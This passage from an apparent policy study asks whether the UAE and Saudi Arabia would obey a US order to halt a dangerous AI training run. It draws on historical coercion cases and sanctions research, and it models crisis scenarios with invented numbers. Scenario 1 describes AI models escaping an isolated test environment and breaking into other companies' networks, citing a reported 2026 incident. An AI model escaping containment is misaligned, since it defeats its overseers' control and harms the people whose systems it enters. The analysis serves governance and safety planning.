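A Gulf state may gain more from a Chinese offer by using it to bargain with Washington than by accepting it. A visible visit by a Chinese delegation could persuade American officials to pay compensation, narrow the order or extend the deadline. There is some precedent for this, since the Trump administration defended the 2025 chip deals partly by warning that the Gulf states might otherwise turn to China. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that other American officials saw Huawei's offer of a few thousand second-rate chips as evidence that Washington did not need to hurry. Officials who think this way would probably refuse to make concessions in response to a Chinese offer, at least if the offer were for chips.

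Beijing might also decline to help. If Chinese experts thought the training run was dangerous, Beijing would have its own reasons to want it stopped and could pass the warning on to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. A ruler who suspected Washington of inventing the danger to protect American companies would have more reason to believe the warning if it also came from China.

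## How security dependants have answered US demands

Saudi Arabia has relied on American weapons and protection for most of its modern history, and the UAE has done so since the 1990s. Both have turned down important American requests in that time, usually without losing the protection. None of those requests concerned AI. The closest parallels are Washington's demands that South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, all of which depended on the US, stop work that could lead to a nuclear bomb.

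### The oil embargo of 1973–74

In 1973 Saudi Arabia was buying American weapons and counting on the United States to deter Soviet-armed neighbours such as Iraq. That October, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States flew weapons to Israel. Saudi Arabia responded by cutting its oil production and, on 20 October, ending oil sales to the United States. By January the world oil price had roughly quadrupled.

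Washington wanted the sales to resume, and in November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger hinted at countermeasures. The Saudi oil minister replied that the kingdom could cut its output by 80 percent, and would blow up oilfields if the Americans tried to seize them. King Faisal lifted the five-month embargo in March 1974, after Kissinger had negotiated an Israeli pullback in Egypt and begun work on another in Syria. Three months later the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement to expand economic and military cooperation.

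A ruler who depended on American protection had openly defied Washington for months and ended up with closer ties to it. But Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, counts the embargo as an Arab failure because the United States and the Netherlands refused to change their policies towards Israel.

The embargo also suggests that American companies in the Gulf may obey the host government over their own. Four American oil companies owned most of Aramco, which produced the kingdom's oil, yet Aramco enforced the Saudi embargo against the United States, including its armed forces. It had little choice, since its wells were in Saudi Arabia. Amazon could shut down a model in the Gulf from the United States, but a company that has spent billions on a Gulf data centre would still be reluctant to anger a government that could seize it.

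### Saudi bases in the Iraq war of 2003

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States asked to use Saudi airspace and Prince Sultan Air Base. About 5,000 American troops were already in the kingdom, mainly to contain Saddam Hussein. But the Saudi public strongly opposed the war, and the government announced that nobody would attack Iraq from its soil.

In private, Saudi Arabia gave Washington much of what it wanted. American commanders ran the air campaign from the base, tanker and surveillance aircraft flew from Saudi airfields, and special forces crossed into Iraq from the north of the kingdom. The Saudis refused to allow a ground invasion from their territory or, officially, bombing missions. The two sides took months to agree on these terms. Afterwards the United States moved its command centre to Qatar and withdrew nearly all its forces from Saudi Arabia, which suited both governments.

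This is fairly encouraging for a halt order. A Saudi government that refuses in public may still comply in private, so American officials would get further with a confidential request than with a public ultimatum. But the Saudis were able to limit their help in 2003 because the United States could invade Iraq from Kuwait instead. It would have no such alternative if a dangerous model were running in a Saudi data centre.

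### The oil cut of October 2022

In the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration wanted oil prices to stay low, partly to limit the oil income funding Russia's war in Ukraine. It asked Saudi Arabia not to cut production, and the Saudi foreign ministry later said the administration had suggested delaying the cut by a month. On 5 October OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Russia, lowered its output target by two million barrels a day, about 2 percent of world supply.

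Six days later President Biden promised "consequences" for Saudi Arabia, but he imposed no serious ones. In November his administration told an American court that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had immunity from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. By 2023 the administration was negotiating a defence treaty with the crown prince, and in 2024 it resumed selling offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia.

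The crown prince would also decide how to respond to a halt order, and he has good reason to discount American threats. Biden made this threat only after the decision and never specified the punishment. In the compliance test, the episode probably lowered p, the chance that the host loses American support by refusing. But the crown prince would have less reason to resist over AI than over oil, because oil pays for the Saudi state and Humain's data centres so far earn very little.

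### The UAE and the sanctions on Russia

In January 2022 Houthi missiles and drones killed three people in Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent fighter aircraft and a destroyer to help defend the city. Five weeks later, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the UAE abstained on a US-backed resolution at the UN Security Council. It never joined the Western sanctions. Russian money and businesses moved to Dubai, and traders there resold Western electronics to Russia.

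American officials visited repeatedly to demand that the UAE stop this trade. The UAE acted faster when complying was easier. The Emirati central bank withdrew the licence of the Russian bank MTS's Abu Dhabi branch about five weeks after the United States sanctioned the bank in February 2023. Stopping the resale of electronics would have meant policing thousands of small traders, and progress there was much slower. The United States blacklisted dozens of companies in the UAE but did not punish the government, and in September 2024 it named the country a Major Defense Partner.

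The UAE obeyed an order to close a named bank, which resembles an order to stop a named training run. But the bank was small and Russian, while G42 belongs to the ruling family's own circle. The UAE also took five weeks to comply, which would be far too long in an AI crisis.

### Airspace and bases in the Iran war

In late January 2026, when an American attack on Iran looked likely, the UAE and Saudi Arabia both said they would not let the US use their territory or airspace for it. They hoped Iran would spare them if war came, but when it came, Iran did not.

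The July Federal Register notice that eased chip exports to the UAE credited the country with a "key role" in the American campaign but did not describe what the Emiratis had done. The notice also said the new export status would equip the Emirati armed forces to support American interests in the region.

Iranian missiles had hit the UAE before it came round to the US position, so it had its own reasons to help, and these may have mattered more than American pressure. In an AI crisis, the equivalent of those strikes would be a model that had begun to attack Emirati networks.

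The UAE also expected something in return. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials approached the White House about chips after the campaign began. They cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Washington took about four months to grant the upgrade. Given this precedent, Emirati officials might well expect a similar reward for stopping a training run.

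### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In the early 1970s South Korea's ruler, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. President Nixon had decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. By late 1974 American officials had learned that he was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium for a bomb from used reactor fuel. Burr (2017) follows the dispute through declassified cables in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*.

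Few states have depended on the United States more than South Korea. American troops guarded it against North Korea, and by the early 1970s it imported over half its energy (Lanoszka 2018, *Atomic Assurance*). It planned to replace some of those imports with nuclear power, for which it needed American reactors, fuel and loans.

In late summer 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel the plant. On 8 September the acting foreign minister told him this was impossible, and refused again that autumn. State Department officials then proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for a reactor, according to a memorandum held by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Kissinger approved stronger pressure in December. South Korea gave up the plant early in 1976, about five months after the first request.

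Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, supported the US demand, and French officials said they would accept a cancellation if the manufacturer got its costs back. Alongside Washington's threats, President Ford assured Park that American troops would stay.

Evidence also helped. The South Korean ambassador had argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. American officials replied that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs. He called the point "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to cancel the plant. American officials might have a similar effect in Abu Dhabi if they presented specific evidence that a model was dangerous.

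The South Koreans complained most about unequal treatment, because Japan was buying a much larger plant from France without American objections. Gulf officials would make the same complaint if a halt order covered Abu Dhabi but not Texas.

American pressure on South Korea worked, but slowly. The demand was also easier to meet than a halt order would be, because South Korea only had to give up buying a plant that did not yet exist, rather than switch off something already running.

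Seoul remained interested in the bomb after the plant's cancellation. White House staff had warned Kissinger in 1975 that stopping the plant would not remove Park's reasons for wanting a bomb. Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November 1976 after promising to withdraw all American troops from South Korea, and the next month Park's government set up an institute to study reprocessing and nuclear fuel. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but according to Lanoszka, South Korea continued to violate the rules on nuclear material into the early 1980s.

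### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan gave in much faster than South Korea but also cheated more. It had an American defence treaty against China and needed American help for its nuclear power stations. In November 1973 its foreign minister told visiting American experts that Taiwan had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. By 1976 Washington had what it considered conclusive evidence that Taiwan was secretly trying to get reprocessing technology.

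In September 1976 the American ambassador demanded that no nuclear fuel be reprocessed in Taiwan, and within days Taiwan promised in writing not to reprocess any (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). By January 1977 American officials had learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

Washington then sent experts to inspect the institute. An official, probably an international inspector, also found an unmonitored exit from the pond that held used fuel from the institute's research reactor. On 26 March 1977 the State Department demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and end all work that could produce bomb material. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted the demands in April. By early May the reactor was off and a suspect laboratory had closed.

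Taiwan's reactor shutdown is the case that most resembles obedience to a halt order. When Washington demanded it, Taiwan stopped a working reactor within six weeks and admitted inspectors. Only a few officials at the institute knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story, and a Gulf data centre could close under the same excuse. In December, Washington set conditions for a restart, including plans for the used fuel and stronger safeguards, and the reactor restarted in 1978.

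In 1978 American inspectors found signs of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and Chiang had to make a new promise. He complained that few other countries would tolerate such treatment.

Taiwan lost its alliance with the US despite complying. In December 1978 Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the defence treaty. At a symposium shortly afterwards, a senior Taiwanese official argued for nuclear weapons, saying that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". For the treaty, c in the compliance test, the chance of losing support after complying, was now 100%. Washington kept some leverage because Taiwan still needed American weapons and reactor fuel.

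In the late 1980s Taiwan again began building a secret plant to separate plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. This time the CIA had an informant, Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director. The CIA took him out of the country in January 1988, the same month President Chiang died. ABC 17 News reported that the Reagan administration took this opportunity to press Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan dismantled the plant and closed the reactor.

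American officials needed inspectors and a spy to enforce a promise that Taiwan had first made fifteen years earlier. A hidden training run would probably be harder to detect, because plutonium is radioactive and requires special buildings, while a saved copy of an AI model fits on a few storage drives.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

A US threat can become useless when Washington needs the threatened country's help with something else, as happened with Pakistan. In April 1979 the United States cut off most aid because Pakistan was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the United States offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress waived the law that had required the cut-off.

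Washington still told Pakistan to limit its nuclear programme. In September 1984 President Reagan asked its ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, a level suitable for power stations but not for bombs. Zia agreed, but Pakistan went well beyond the limit within about two years. A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept certifying this through 1989 despite growing evidence of a weapons programme.

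Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb, and the US stopped its aid to Pakistan, along with deliveries of fighter aircraft that Pakistan was paying for. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

Pakistan had more at stake than any Gulf state would have over a training run, because it had lost half its country in a war with India in 1971, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. But Washington was in much the same position then as it is in the Gulf now. It needs Emirati bases and cooperation against Iran, and a president at war with Iran might accept a doubtful assurance from Abu Dhabi, as Reagan did from Zia.

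### When pressure on a protected state works

Researchers disagree about which threats changed these governments' minds. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) examines West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy concluded that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally, since protection alone may not satisfy it. In a favourable review, *Article Review 50*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2016) explains that Gerzhoy, like Schelling, thought the threat must come with an assurance. Whether the threat succeeds then depends on how much the ally needs the protector's military help.

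American protection alone often failed to stop states from seeking nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 27 states under it during the Cold War explored or pursued them. Miller also pointed out that Gerzhoy left it unclear how much assurance is enough. West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again when Washington dropped a plan to share control of some, even though hundreds of thousands of American troops were stationed there.

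Lanoszka doubted that threats of abandonment were the main reason for these successes. He argued that if an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it should make it want one more. He found no document proving that Washington had explicitly threatened to end its alliance with South Korea. A British ambassador's note instead records Sneider saying that he was to threaten to end economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons. Lanoszka therefore thought economic and technological pressure worked better, provided the protector also restored the ally's confidence in its defence.

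His argument fits the Gulf well. If the Gulf states want AI partly as insurance against US withdrawal, as Cook suggested, a threat to withdraw would make AI more valuable to them, while a threat to withhold chips would not.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that since the late 1970s the prospect of US sanctions had deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but had failed to stop programmes already under way. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University article about his research, adds that the states most dependent on the United States were the most likely not to start one. Lanoszka questioned part of this explanation because the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan so quietly that other governments may not have learned from their experience.

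A halt order targets work already under way, and Miller found that sanctions fail against such work. This suggests that Washington should agree on rules for dangerous training with both Gulf governments before anyone starts a run. However, the states that kept going despite sanctions had already shown that they wanted nuclear weapons more than they wanted to avoid the penalty. A Gulf government that had never expected a halt order might be more willing to comply.

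### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covered 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. They scored each case on two scales from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing sanctions got its way and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 40 cases, about a third.

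Pape reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five. He counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after a threat or sanction, and no other explanation for the change was more convincing.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Military force or a coup decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
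| The evidence could not settle it | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape also removed 30 cases from the full list as duplicates, trade disputes or acts of war. That left five successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent. South Korea's cancellation of the reprocessing plant is one of the five, though he thought its causes were unclear. Taiwan's 1976 promise is among the failures because the work continued.

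He also found no statistically significant link between how much the target's economy lost and whether it gave way. Iraq lost 48 percent of its output to sanctions in the 1990s and held out for more than five years. Sanctions that succeeded, or arguably did, took 14 months on average.

Pape was asking whether economic sanctions can achieve political aims without military force, so his 6 percent is not a forecast for a halt order. Kimberly Ann Elliott answered him in the journal *International Security*, and he replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree largely about whether to count cases where sanctions helped alongside other pressure. Anyone predicting Gulf behaviour should count them, because Washington could threaten access to chips, money and interceptors together. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best* (2019) gives the consensus view that sanctions bring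 some meaningful change in behaviour about 40 percent of the time, but that is a much easier standard to meet than stopping work by a deadline.

Allies also give way more often than enemies. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner reanalysed the data from Hufbauer and his colleagues and studied Russia's pressure on other former Soviet states. He found that governments impose sanctions most readily on adversaries but win larger concessions from allies. *Serious About Sanctions*, in The National Interest, explains that adversaries expect further disputes and fear that giving in now will weaken them later, which allies have less reason to worry about.

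The same article mentions another possible reason, which is that most American allies are democracies, whose elites care more about foreign opinion. If that were the main reason, the finding would tell us little about two monarchies. But South Korea and Taiwan both made concessions in the 1970s, when they were dictatorships. Burr suggests that authoritarian rule made it easier for Taiwan's leaders to decide without regard to public opinion. The bigger difficulty in applying the finding to the Gulf is that its rulers expect more disputes with Washington, over chips, oil and China, so Drezner's reasoning implies they would behave somewhat more like adversaries.

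### Threats that never become sanctions

Selection bias affects all these success rates, because the cases researchers can see differ systematically from the ones they can't. When a threat works at once, there are no sanctions to count, and both governments may keep the threat secret.

Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden weapons programme. Sixty never start, because they expect to be punished. Of the 40 that start, 25 stop when Washington threatens them in private. The other 15 carry on and face sanctions, and three then give way. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds three successes in 15, or 20 percent, even though American pressure changed the behaviour of 88 of the 100 governments.

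For a halt order, the relevant group is the 40 governments that had already started a programme. Pressure stopped 28 of them, or 70 percent, which is much higher than the visible 20 percent but much lower than 88 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find because a government that never started a programme may not have wanted one.

The record can also overstate compliance, because American officials tend not to make demands that they expect an ally to refuse. In an AI crisis, they would have to send the order to whichever state hosted the dangerous work, even if they expected it to refuse.

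### The cases compared

The ratings in the table are judgements. Its entries on Khalifa port, the F-35s and G42 concern the Emirati disputes over China described earlier.

| Case | Clarity of demand | Stakes for the host | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi oil embargo, 1973–74 | High | High | Easy | Defied for five months |
| Saudi bases, 2003 | High | High in public, lower in private | Easy | Partial compliance, mostly secret |
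| Saudi oil cut, 2022 | High | High | Easy | Refused, with no serious penalty |
| UAE and Russia sanctions, from 2022 | Mixed | Low for one bank, higher for trade | Hard | Closed a bank in about five weeks; slow on trade |
| Khalifa port, 2021 | High | Low | Easy | Stopped, then reportedly resumed |
| F-35s and Huawei, 2021 | High | Moderate | Fairly easy | Kept Huawei and suspended the purchase |
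| G42 and China, 2023–24 | Fairly high | Moderate, with compensation | Mixed | Largely complied over months |
| Gulf territory and the Iran war, 2026 | Unclear | High | Easy | Both refused beforehand; the UAE later helped |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | High | Moderate | Fairly easy | Cancelled after two refusals; some work resumed |
| Taiwan, 1976 | High | High | Hard | Promised within days, then broke the promise |
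| Taiwan, 1977 | Very high | High | Easier with inspectors | Reactor off within six weeks; suspicions returned |
| Taiwan, 1988 | High | High | Hard without an informant | Plant dismantled and reactor closed |
| Pakistan, 1980s | High, but unenforced | Very high | Moderate | Continued to a bomb |

Host states were more likely to comply with US demands when they gave up something small or received something in return, and compliance lasted better when Americans could inspect the site. In its two clearest refusals, in 1973 and 2022, Saudi Arabia understood exactly what Washington wanted but would not give way on oil, its main source of income. The UAE more often complied in part, then kept or quietly resumed whatever mattered to it.

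Thirteen cases are too few to give a probability, and these are well known partly because they caused trouble. But they count heavily against the claim that dependence ensures obedience. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States at least as much as the Gulf states do, yet one refused US demands twice and the other broke its word. Washington never threatened to use all its leverage at once in these cases, as it might in an AI crisis, but it had strong reasons not to, and most of them would still apply.

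The cases are weakest as evidence of how quickly a Gulf state would comply. South Korea and Taiwan were still years from a bomb, so Washington seldom set a deadline of days, and their slowness doesn't prove that a Gulf government would need as long. Taiwan's written promise of September 1976 shows that a dependent government can agree within days. But the fastest shutdown of a working facility in these cases, that of Taiwan's reactor in 1977, took several weeks.

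## How a crisis would change the calculation

A Gulf ruler in an AI crisis might have a day to answer Washington, whereas South Korea and Taiwan took weeks or months. He might also believe that the work Washington wanted stopped would soon determine which countries would be rich and safe for a generation.

Under the compliance test, a host obeys if its gain from continuing (V) minus the danger to itself (D) is smaller than American leverage, (p − c) × L. L is what the host would lose if American support ended, p is the chance of that loss if it defies the order, and c is the chance if it complies. A crisis could change all five variables.

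### What happens to each term

The gain from continuing could be much larger if the ruler expected AI to settle the balance of power soon, but his share would depend on who owns the model. The UAE wants to build the infrastructure behind AI and is not trying to compete with the United States in the most advanced models, according to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026). If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI keeps the model and the UAE gets rent, access and some influence.

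An order to stop running models could also disrupt everyday government services. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* describes TAMM, an Abu Dhabi platform built by G42, Microsoft and OpenAI, through which residents renew licences, register cars and use health services. The Straits Times reported that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. If the UAE does this, a complete halt would shut down part of its administration.

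The test uses the ruler's own estimate of the danger. If a model were attacking Emirati banks, he would hear about it from the banks. If it had not yet attacked anything, he would probably hear about the danger only from Washington, and the more he distrusted Washington, the less weight he would give the warning.

A crisis could make Washington's threat to punish a refusal more or less believable. A frightened US government would be readier to carry it out than one objecting to telecom equipment. But the few officials who could approve a freeze of Emirati assets would be busy with the crisis, and they might need Emirati bases at the same time.

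In a crisis, a Gulf ruler who complied could face a greater chance of losing US support afterwards. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney discussed a similar problem for China. He argued that if AI made the United States overwhelmingly strong, almost nothing it had promised beforehand would bind it afterwards. If a Gulf ruler halts AI work and the United States goes on to dominate, it will need his bases and money much less, and he will be relying on its gratitude.

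Finally, future chips are worth little to a ruler who thinks they will arrive too late to matter. The earlier example split American support into protection worth 80 and chips worth 20, which contributed 4 and 14 to leverage. Suppose the ruler now sees a three in four chance that AI will settle the balance of power within a year, after which deliveries won't matter. He then values the chips at 5 instead of 20, so their contribution falls to 3.5 and total leverage falls from 18 to 7.5. Withholding chips, Washington's most credible threat, loses most of its force, while freezing assets or cutting off missile warnings would still hurt immediately.

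### Four crises in numbers

The numbers in the table are invented. L stays near 100, which is generous to Washington because a ruler with a short time horizon would value American support less.

| Situation | V | D | p | c | L | Net gain | Leverage | Likeliest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 40 | Prompt compliance |
| 1. System out of control in the Gulf | 10 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 | −50 | 60 | Prompt compliance |
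| 2. Worldwide stop, secret evidence | 60 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 40 | Delay and bargaining |
| 3. Gulf sites stop, US sites continue | 50 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 20 | Covert continuation |
| 4. US–China confrontation | 60 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 90 | 50 | 45 | Delay and bargaining |

### Scenario 1: a system out of control

Suppose a model in Abu Dhabi escapes its test environment and starts breaking into Emirati banks and power companies. A milder version has already happened in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

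The host has little use for a model that nobody controls, so V falls to 10, while D rises to 60. The host would want to stop even if Washington had no leverage, and might well do so before an order arrived. Both Gulf governments would probably comply promptly.

Even in a crisis, Gulf states might disagree with Washington about how much to switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling OpenAI's models "rogue" because, they argue, the models followed their instructions and people failed to contain them properly. An Emirati official could use the same argument to propose containing one model better instead of shutting down the whole campus, particularly if ministries were using the other models there.

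Compliance would be less certain if the system attacked only foreign networks. With D at 5 and V back at 30, the host's net gain from continuing would be 25. Leverage of 60 would still outweigh that gain, but the host would now be stopping because of American pressure. Managers at the site might also hide the escape from their own government for a few days, leaving the ruler less informed than Washington.

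### Scenario 2: a worldwide stop on secret evidence

Washington orders every large training run in the world to stop, including those in the United States, and will not say why. The ruler thinks there is a one in four chance that the warning is true. If it is, continuing would do the host harm worth 80, so he sets D at 20. V is 60, because a host that kept going while everyone else had stopped would gain a lead. He sets c at 0.2 because he doesn't know when or whether the stop will end.

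The two sides of the test are then equal, and the host averages −20 whether it complies or refuses. If the run has ten weeks left and its benefits and dangers build up evenly, one more week brings the host a tenth of the net gain, or 4. If Washington treats the week as normal diplomacy, so that the host's chance of losing support rises by only two percentage points, the delay takes away 2. A host that stops after a week therefore averages −18, slightly better than if it complies at once or refuses, and has time to ask for evidence.

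Cheating could look even better to the host, with an expected payoff of −12 if it can hide half the work and has a 0.3 chance of being caught. But a secret programme takes time to arrange, and a ruler who thinks the danger may be real has good reason to find out more before starting one. The host would therefore probably delay first, but continuing in secret would be a serious possibility later at any cluster that no American can enter.

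Evidence for the warning would change the ruler's response most. If it raised his belief from 25 to 50 percent, D would be 40 and his net gain would be 20, well below the leverage.

### Scenario 3: a halt for the Gulf but not for Texas

In this scenario, Washington stops large training runs in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh but lets them continue in Abilene, Texas. The ruler will ask why training that is too dangerous for the Gulf is safe in Texas. There could be an honest answer, such as that Chinese spies have got into the Gulf site or that missiles might hit it. But he thinks the warning has only a one in ten chance of being true, which makes D equal to 8.

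A Gulf leader could also easily explain the order as an attempt to keep AI in American hands. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax" because he wanted them to build at home, according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). At the same news conference he said the most advanced AI must stay in American hands, according to Rainey's *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (2026). MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) judged that the threat added policy risk to a $153 billion pipeline of data centres in the region.

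Trump gave no details, and nothing may come of the idea. It also fits badly with his administration's decision four months earlier to ease chip sales to the UAE. But a ruler who had heard the idea could easily suspect that a halt in the Gulf was the first step in moving the work to America, and that he would lose his chips even if he obeyed. That puts c at 0.5 and leverage at only 20. V is a little lower than in the worldwide stop because MGX owns stakes in the American developers and would profit from their work in Texas.

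The host does better by refusing openly (−28) than by complying (−50). Continuing covertly beats both if the host can hide more than two-thirds of the work, again assuming a 0.3 chance of detection. The UAE would most likely do this at clusters G42 runs itself, since it has usually preferred partial compliance to a public quarrel. Saudi Arabia might refuse openly, as it did over oil in 2022, though Humain has little frontier training to protect so far. In either country, work at sites run by American companies would stop unless the government seized the sites.

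The simplest way for Washington to get compliance would be to pause comparable American sites at the same time. If the danger was confined to one Gulf site, Washington would have to show the host government why.

### Scenario 4: Beijing backs a refusal

Suppose the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan, and Washington orders G42 to stop a training run that it thinks could help China. Beijing offers the UAE engineers, diplomatic cover and, later, chips if it refuses the order.

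Some of this help could begin quickly. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes data centres and telephone networks that Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built in the Gulf over nearly a decade, many of them still working. Chinese models are usable too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by British and American government institutes in July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

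Chinese help reduces L only to 90 and raises p to 0.8, because Washington would regard a refusal backed by Beijing as changing sides. But c also rises, to 0.3, since American ships and interceptors might leave for the Pacific whatever the host did. Leverage is then 45 and the net gain is 50, so the host narrowly prefers to refuse.

Washington could reverse such a small margin with a small concession, such as a delivery of interceptors or a guaranteed restart, and Beijing could then raise its own offer. Both Gulf governments would have strong reason to delay while the two bid against each other. Saudi Arabia could probably hold out longer because, unlike the UAE's G42, it never cut ties with Chinese suppliers.

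An Iranian attack in the same week would end the bidding, because the host would need American missile warnings. If that need raised L to 140, leverage would be 70 and the host would comply. A Chinese warning that the training run was dangerous would also make the host comply, by raising D.

### Why suspicion counts twice

In the second and third scenarios, the host cannot see the danger for itself, so its view of American motives largely determines D. That view also determines c, because a government that would invent a danger to help its own companies would probably also break a promise to let the work restart. In the first scenario the danger is visible, and in the fourth the host already knows that both powers are acting as rivals.

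In the third scenario, the host would still defy the order if Washington made its threat more credible and raised p from 0.7 to 0.9, because leverage would reach only 40, just below the ruler's net gain of 42. Doubling the host's dependence would also raise leverage to only 40. If the ruler instead came to think the warning had a 60 percent chance of being true and put c at 0.2, his net gain would fall from 42 to 2 and leverage would rise from 20 to 50, so he would obey.

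Washington's June 2026 order cutting off foreign users from Anthropic's models would make that trust harder to win. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Washington published no criteria for the order and at first made no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) report in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* that within three days the order had revived plans for national AI in India, Europe and elsewhere.

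Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They conclude that such assurances are never fully credible.

A ruler facing the second scenario could also draw a more hopeful lesson from June, that a sudden and unexplained order can be temporary. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. This is less reassuring in the third scenario, because the June order was aimed only at foreigners.

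Motives are also hard to read when policy comes from one man. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump had not told his own officials about the data centre tax before he announced it. An Emirati diplomat who asked the Commerce Department about American intentions that morning could have received a sincere answer that turned out to be wrong later that day.

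### Who decides in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed would make the decision for the UAE, with Sheikh Tahnoun of G42 advising him, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman would make it for Saudi Arabia.

Because power is concentrated in the ruler, neither government would have to win a parliamentary vote or wait for a court, and a call from the palace could stop a state-backed company's cluster within the hour. But the ruler could order a refusal just as quickly. A small circle also keeps secrets better, which makes it easier to continue AI work covertly. Concentrated power therefore probably speeds up whatever the ruler already wants to do, which would help a halt in the first scenario and hurt it in the third.

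It also makes the outcome depend on the beliefs of very few people. Sheikh Tahnoun could probably grasp a technical warning faster than anyone else in the Emirati leadership, but his company would lose the most by acting on it. An engineer at G42 who agreed with the Americans might hesitate to tell him so. The Saudi crown prince has no adviser with Tahnoun's combination of roles, so American officials would have fewer people to persuade in Riyadh and fewer ways to repair the relationship if the prince was angry with them.

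Slightly more people in the UAE may have to know about a US order to halt AI, and about any plan to evade it, as the country spreads out its data centres. The mountains that could shelter the most sensitive sites are partly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, two northern emirates with their own rulers, although Abu Dhabi would still decide whether to obey.

### Could Washington simply use force?

In a grave enough crisis, the United States might not ask for consent. It has forces near Stargate UAE. If a data centre's owner refused to stop, the United States could sabotage the facility or, in an extreme case, attack it.

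Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the rival was about to gain overwhelming power through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter everyone from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligent AI, China would act to prevent this, and the United States would back down. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, which multiply to roughly 25 percent.

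He doubts that China would act, partly because two nuclear powers would fear escalation. That fear would be much weaker in the Gulf, because neither monarchy has nuclear weapons and both need the American military. In this respect, the threat of force is more plausible against Abu Dhabi than against Beijing or Washington.

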